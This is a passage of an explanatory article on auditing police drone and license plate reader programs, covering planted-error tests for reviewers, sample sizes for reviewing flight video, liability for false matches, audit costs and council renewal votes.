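A rejection rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose they reject 5 of every 100 license plate matches. If 5 were wrong, the reviewers may be doing excellent work, but if 20 were wrong, they are missing at least 15. The auditor usually can't tell which, because nobody records whether each match was correct.

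An auditor can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some, since the auditor knows the right answers. The auditor might insert a match in which one digit of the plate differs, or attach a record for a truck to a picture of a sedan. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, their score is 90 percent, but with so few tests their true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 percent. If they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82 to 95 percent. A department can spread those 100 tests over a year at two a week. The software must block planted alerts from reaching officers even when the reviewer approves them, because a fake report of a stolen truck could lead officers to point guns at a real driver.

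An auditor can also time approvals, which is easier than planting errors. If a careful person needs eight seconds to compare two plates and the median approval takes three, at least half the approvals involved no proper comparison. Staff who know they are being timed can wait before they click, so the auditor should consider approval times alongside the results from the planted errors.

### How many flights to review

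Other faults, such as a pilot zooming into a bedroom window, show up only in the video. An auditor can't watch every flight in a busy program but can calculate how many are enough to review.

Suppose 1 percent of flights contain a certain fault. The chance that one randomly chosen flight is free of it is 0.99. The chance that *n* flights are all free of it is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, the auditor needs that figure to fall below 0.05:

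0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.0500 (just over) and 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

So the auditor must review 299 flights. The number rises as the fault becomes rarer, from 59 for a fault in 5 percent of flights to 2,995 for a fault in 0.1 percent.

If the auditor finds nothing in 299 flights, the fault probably affects fewer than 1 percent of the program's flights. Chula Vista has recently flown about 230 missions a month, or 2,760 a year, so a fault in 0.9 percent of them would still mean about 25 bad flights a year. The 1 percent figure also holds only if the auditor recognizes the fault every time. An auditor who notices it four times out of five would need to find nothing in 373 flights to draw the same conclusion.

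The auditor should draw the sample from the aircraft's own flight records, because flights that a pilot starts by hand may be missing from the dispatch system. The sampling also has to happen throughout the year. If police delete footage after 60 days, an auditor who arrives in December can watch only the last two months of flights. Choosing about 25 flights at random each month and keeping their video until the review is complete avoids this problem.

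Random sampling often misses rare but serious events. If three flights a year go over protests, a random sample of 299 flights from 2,760 will probably include none of them. The auditor should therefore review every flight over a protest, every flight that led to force, and every stop that began with an automated match, in addition to the random sample.

### Who is liable

When a drone program harms someone in the United States, that person might sue the officer, the agency or the vendor, and each has a different defense.

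Federal civil-rights law allows suits against officers who violate constitutional rights. But courts dismiss many of these suits under qualified immunity, which protects an officer unless earlier rulings had clearly established that the conduct was unlawful. Courts have decided few drone cases, so that protection may be strong in suits over drone use.

A city isn't automatically liable under that law for what its officers do. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, the injured person must show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. An audit that found a problem the city then left unfixed for a year would help show this. State law can add other claims. The ACLU of Northern California and the American Friends Service Committee warn that a California city that ignores AB 481 can't legally use the equipment and risks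 liability.

The vendor may owe the city damages for breaking the contract, but software contracts often cap damages. A driver whom police stopped because of a false match did not sign the contract and would have to persuade a court that the vendor was negligent or the product was defective.

A drone program can harm someone without the police, the city or the vendor being held responsible. For example, software might misread a plate, the pilot might confirm the reading after two seconds, and officers might stop the driver at gunpoint. The officers can say they relied on the pilot, and the pilot can say a dozen alerts were waiting. The city can produce a policy requiring pilots to check, and the vendor can produce a manual with the same instruction for the city. All of them may be telling the truth, and the driver may still receive no compensation.

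A city can reduce this risk by assigning each check to one role and allowing enough time for it. It can require the vendor to disclose the software's known error rates and to cover the city's losses when the software exceeds them. It can also promise to compensate people harmed by false matches without making them prove who was at fault. If a council finds this promise too expensive, that suggests it doesn't expect the system to be reliable enough.

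### The objection about time and staff

Police say they don't have time for such checks. A law firm for the California Police Chiefs Association told the state's Supreme Court that the Chula Vista ruling would discourage departments from using drones because of the time needed to retrieve, review and redact video. Berkeley police want drones partly because they are short of officers, and paperwork could use up the time that drones save.

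The objection is reasonable for checks that delay a flight, such as Berkeley's requirement that three officials approve each use, but audits take place afterward and delay nothing. They are also much cheaper than public release, because an auditor with lawful access doesn't need anyone to blur the video first. Chula Vista's footage from March 2021 averaged about 15 minutes per call, so watching the footage from 299 calls at normal speed would take about 75 hours. If checking the logs takes as long again, one person could finish the review in less than four weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $15,000, or about 5 percent of the $277,000 a year that Berkeley police expected to pay for the lease and radar. A small department with 150 flights a year could watch all its footage in about a week.

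Using planted errors and complaints takes more time, and an outside auditor charges more than a clerk. The city should budget for both from the start. If it can afford a program only without an audit, the council should take that into account when comparing the program with other uses of the money.

### The yearly vote and the option to stop

The council should receive the audit before it votes on renewal. Berkeley asked for an assessment of its license plate readers at least 30 days before their extension ends, and the same deadline would suit drones. The audit should list every automated feature switched on during the year, since the program up for renewal may differ from the one the council approved.

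Councils sometimes end surveillance programs they had approved. On November 16, 2026, San Diego's council voted unanimously to end the city's use of Flock plate readers, five months after a majority had voted to continue, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a local news report reposted by the community group PANA. EFF wants communities to remain able to end a drone program that isn't working.

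A council can have the right to end a drone program and still find it very hard to do so. Berkeley police agreed to leave at least three positions unfunded to pay for drones, and told the board that the city would cap the number of officers. If the council later dropped the drones, the city would have neither the aircraft nor the officers until it had hired and trained replacements. Chula Vista also tried to pay for its program out of salaries, according to Maftah, and its council eventually approved $1.5 million a year. A city can keep the option of ending its program by holding such positions vacant during the trial and abolishing them only after the program has met its targets. The contract should let the city leave without penalty at each annual vote and take its records, and it should require the vendor to delete its copies.
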